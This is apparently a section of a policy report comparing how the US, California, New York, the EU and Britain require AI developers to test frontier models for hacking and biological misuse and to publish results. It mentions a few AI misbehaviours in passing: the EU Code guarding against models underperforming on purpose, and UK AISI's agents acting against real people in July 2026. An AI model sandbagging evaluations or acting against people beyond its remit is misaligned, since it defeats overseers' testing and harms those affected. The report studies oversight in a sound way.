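A rule requiring companies to respond to outside findings need not require them to agree. A company might show that the tester used a faulty task or that its filters already block the request, and then leave the model unchanged. If it had to publish that explanation, even in general terms, a future study could distinguish findings that companies had rejected from those they had never answered.

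## What governments require companies to test and publish

A company that doesn't respond to an outside tester's finding usually breaks no law, because few laws deal with misuse testing. A government can require a developer to do any of four things: test its models, report the results to the government, publish them, and give an outside tester access. As of December 2026, only the European Union directly requires developers of the most capable models to test them. California requires developers to publish what testing they did. The US federal government and Britain rely on voluntary arrangements.

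| Regime | Test the model | Tell the government | Tell the public | Admit an outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | No | No; a developer may offer a model for up to 30 days | No | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only as the company's own published framework provides | Serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use | The framework, and a summary of results with each new model | No, but the company must disclose how far it used one |
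| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Much as in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, in a detailed report | A summary, where necessary | Usually, for companies that signed the Code |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | No |

### The US review of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. A model above a certain level of ability becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

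The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may get the model much later, although news reports often describe this as a review before public release. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

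*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to an official, the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The White House has not published the framework, and what outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework restricts access to the models during the review, keeps them in high-security environments and requires detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

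That last request makes sense if the aim is to learn what customers will get, since an early version can differ a good deal from the final one. But testing later leaves less time to fix problems. SecureBio's early access to GPT-6.2 Astra was useful because OpenAI could still change the model.

Excluding open models is harder to defend. A review before release matters most for open models, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. The framework may leave them out because most are less capable than the best closed models, but the capability threshold alone would have excluded those.

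Nobody outside the process can say how well the White House's voluntary testing framework works. In August the White House had not confirmed which companies would take part or whether any had agreed to submit a model, according to CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

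The secrecy also weakens the scheme because participation is voluntary. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that companies left out of the briefings won't join because they know too little about the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

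Although the framework is described as voluntary, companies may find it hard to refuse in practice. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. A developer that knows this has a reason to cooperate. But this kind of pressure doesn't provide a published standard for companies to meet or results for the public to see.

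### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without review, and outsiders would not know.

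Liu proposes that the Defense Department name some federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff. They don't depend on money from AI developers, and their contracts restrict the outside work they can take. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor would take time, which matters in a 30-day window, but Liu expects the cost to be manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

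This would fix only part of the problem. The centres would be independent of AI companies, but the Defense Department sponsors several of them, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that relies on the department for its budget might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. The proposal would still be a clear improvement because a second group of specialists would see the tests.

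The Federation's other criticism is that there are no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who get the most capable models before anyone else. Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurement standards, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. NIST could easily do this without revealing anything about the tests. It would also address the warning from critics, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

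### The civilian testing centre

The executive order covers hacking but not biology. Biological and chemical testing falls to a centre at NIST, which began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and changed its name again in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological misuse and chemical weapons. The centre also promotes the industry, since its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

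In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which is good access by the standards of outside testing.

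The public sees little of this work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The centre can test those models without permission because anyone can download them, but testing an unreleased American model depends on the company's cooperation, which it can withdraw.

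The centre also helps develop tests. Its first benchmark with Scale AI, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale reports that about 30 models scored about 50% on average and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. A test like this can help the government compare companies' models on equal terms, but no company has to submit a model for testing or change one because of the result.

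### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, what thresholds they use, and how they use third parties to check their assessments and safeguards. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

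SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable but sets no minimum standard for them. It requires no specific tests or scores. A company can also loosen its framework, much as Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to be covered, this rule would have prevented Google from releasing it in March 2025 and waiting six weeks to publish its dangerous-capability results. But a summary can omit the human scores used for comparison, the methods used to elicit the model's capabilities, and the result that would have changed the company's conclusion. A developer could also comply with the disclosure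 requirement by stating that no outsider tested the model.

SB 53 covers biological misuse better than hacking. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step may therefore fall outside the definition, although many of the companies' cyber tests are about that kind of misuse.

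The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's February risk report left out about 50,000 contractors who had access to its models without biological filters. The omission probably would not count as a violation, because SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Most companies did not voluntarily tell readers that something was missing and why.

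New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of this with text close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

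The loss of the record-keeping rule matters for testing because detailed records would have let an investigator reconstruct a disputed result months later without making anything hazardous public.

Congress could override both state laws with a federal one. The Congressional Research Service mentions one bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft that would set rules for transparency and security testing. Another proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Co-sponsor Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

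### The European Union

Among these regimes, only the EU's AI Act directly requires testing. The requirement applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of these models, including open ones, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and regulators have been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover since 2 August 2026, as Enterprise DNA (2026) notes in advice to businesses.

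The EU AI Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the European Commission that its own approach is adequate.

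Signatories must assess four named risks for each covered model, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Under the Code, elicitation should match what realistic attackers could do and guard against a model underperforming on purpose. The company then sends a model report to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim report. The model report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can form its own view of the results.

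If a company complies fully, the AI Office gets much of the information missing from the 2025 model reports. The public gets far less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for the summary.

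The Code also requires companies to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff, except in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

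Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, because testing every minor update from scratch would waste scarce specialists' time, and few organisations can test biological risks well. But the company makes the first judgement in each case. It decides whether a new model is similar enough to an old one. A company that compared only the models' abilities would have missed the loss of refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

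If a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. This is the only power in these regimes that can force a company to let outsiders test its model.

### What the EU rules miss in biology

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that companies still have considerable freedom in how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Companies use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats, so the Office can't easily compare their evaluations. The Office also has limited insight into how companies monitor and respond to new findings, before or after release.

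GovAI also found that evaluations have concentrated on the standard public product and have covered trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions, less consistently. This gap is serious because these programmes are growing. Even if tests find that Anthropic's public Fable model refuses dangerous biology questions, they don't show what a dishonest employee at an approved organisation could get from Mythos. Preventing that misuse depends on vetting, account security and monitoring, which a benchmark can't measure.

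The report makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five areas. Companies should evaluate trusted-access versions, set up monitoring and incident reporting after release, and report how well their safeguards resist misuse. They should also tie each capability threshold to a named response and report uplift in a standard format. STREAM already offers such a format for biology benchmarks, but using it is voluntary. Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

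Stating in advance how a company will respond at each threshold would probably change companies' behaviour most. A company can follow the Code by testing thoroughly and reporting everything, yet still decide after each result that the threshold should be slightly higher. If it had already told the AI Office what it would do at a given level, the Office could ask why it had not done so.

### Britain's voluntary testing

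The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand access to a model, and companies have no duty to tell it their test results. When the government set up AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still relied on voluntary access two years later.

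Even so, AISI has published some of the most informative outside results on hacking, including its tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Its technical skill and good relations with developers have given it access that several regulators lack. The companies benefit too, because they get free expert testing from a government body.

AISI cannot require companies to supply models or publish its findings. It received Claude Opus 4 and o3 before their release in 2025, but the companies' reports included none of its findings. After AISI's own agents acted against real people in July 2026, any developer could have stopped supplying models without giving a reason. A company with an unusually worrying model could also stop without explanation.

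### Should testing be compulsory?

The argument for making tests mandatory is that some companies will otherwise skip them. A company that spends weeks on testing and delays a release loses time to a rival that doesn't, and voluntary schemes attract the companies most willing to be examined. The gaps in the record so far support this. Meta published no misuse results when it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Ho and Berg found no information on whether Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk.

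A duty to publish without a duty to test can discourage testing, because a company that runs fewer tests has fewer embarrassing results to report. Under SB 53, a company can write a framework that commits it to little testing and then follow it. The EU avoids this problem by requiring companies to run the tests first.

The Trump administration objects mainly to the effect on innovation. The executive order attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Delay does harm, particularly to defenders who could use a new model to find and fix flaws. But Anthropic lost access to its market in June even without such rules. A published testing requirement with a fixed time limit might harm a developer less than an export control it could not predict.

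Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than half a percent of revenue for a company just large enough for SB 53's main duties. Small developers could not afford such a trial, but both state laws largely exempt them. The shortage of qualified testers is a bigger obstacle than money. If every covered model suddenly needed an outside biology test, the few groups able to run one would have backlogs, and companies might turn to weaker testers to meet a deadline. A requirement would have to start with the most capable models and expand as more qualified testers became available.

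Secrecy is sometimes necessary to keep test questions out of training data and hazardous details away from attackers, but neither reason explains why the US framework itself is secret. The government could publish which kinds of model it covers, how long reviews take, how many it has done and what happens after a bad result, without releasing any test questions. Secrecy also has security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of models and threats in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

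The most serious objection to requiring these tests by law is that nobody yet knows how to do them well enough. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". It published its first draft guide to measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, only in November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's current term for advanced AI.) A legal pass mark based on the biology benchmarks of 2024 would have been out of date within about a year.

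This is a good argument against fixing particular tests or scores in law. The EU wrote its "state of the art" wording to avoid doing that, but the wording leads to the inconsistency that GovAI found. The argument is much weaker against requiring companies to test by the best methods available, show their reasoning to someone qualified, and let an outside tester in before releasing their most capable models. If the science is immature, a company's own verdict is also less reliable, which makes a second opinion more useful.
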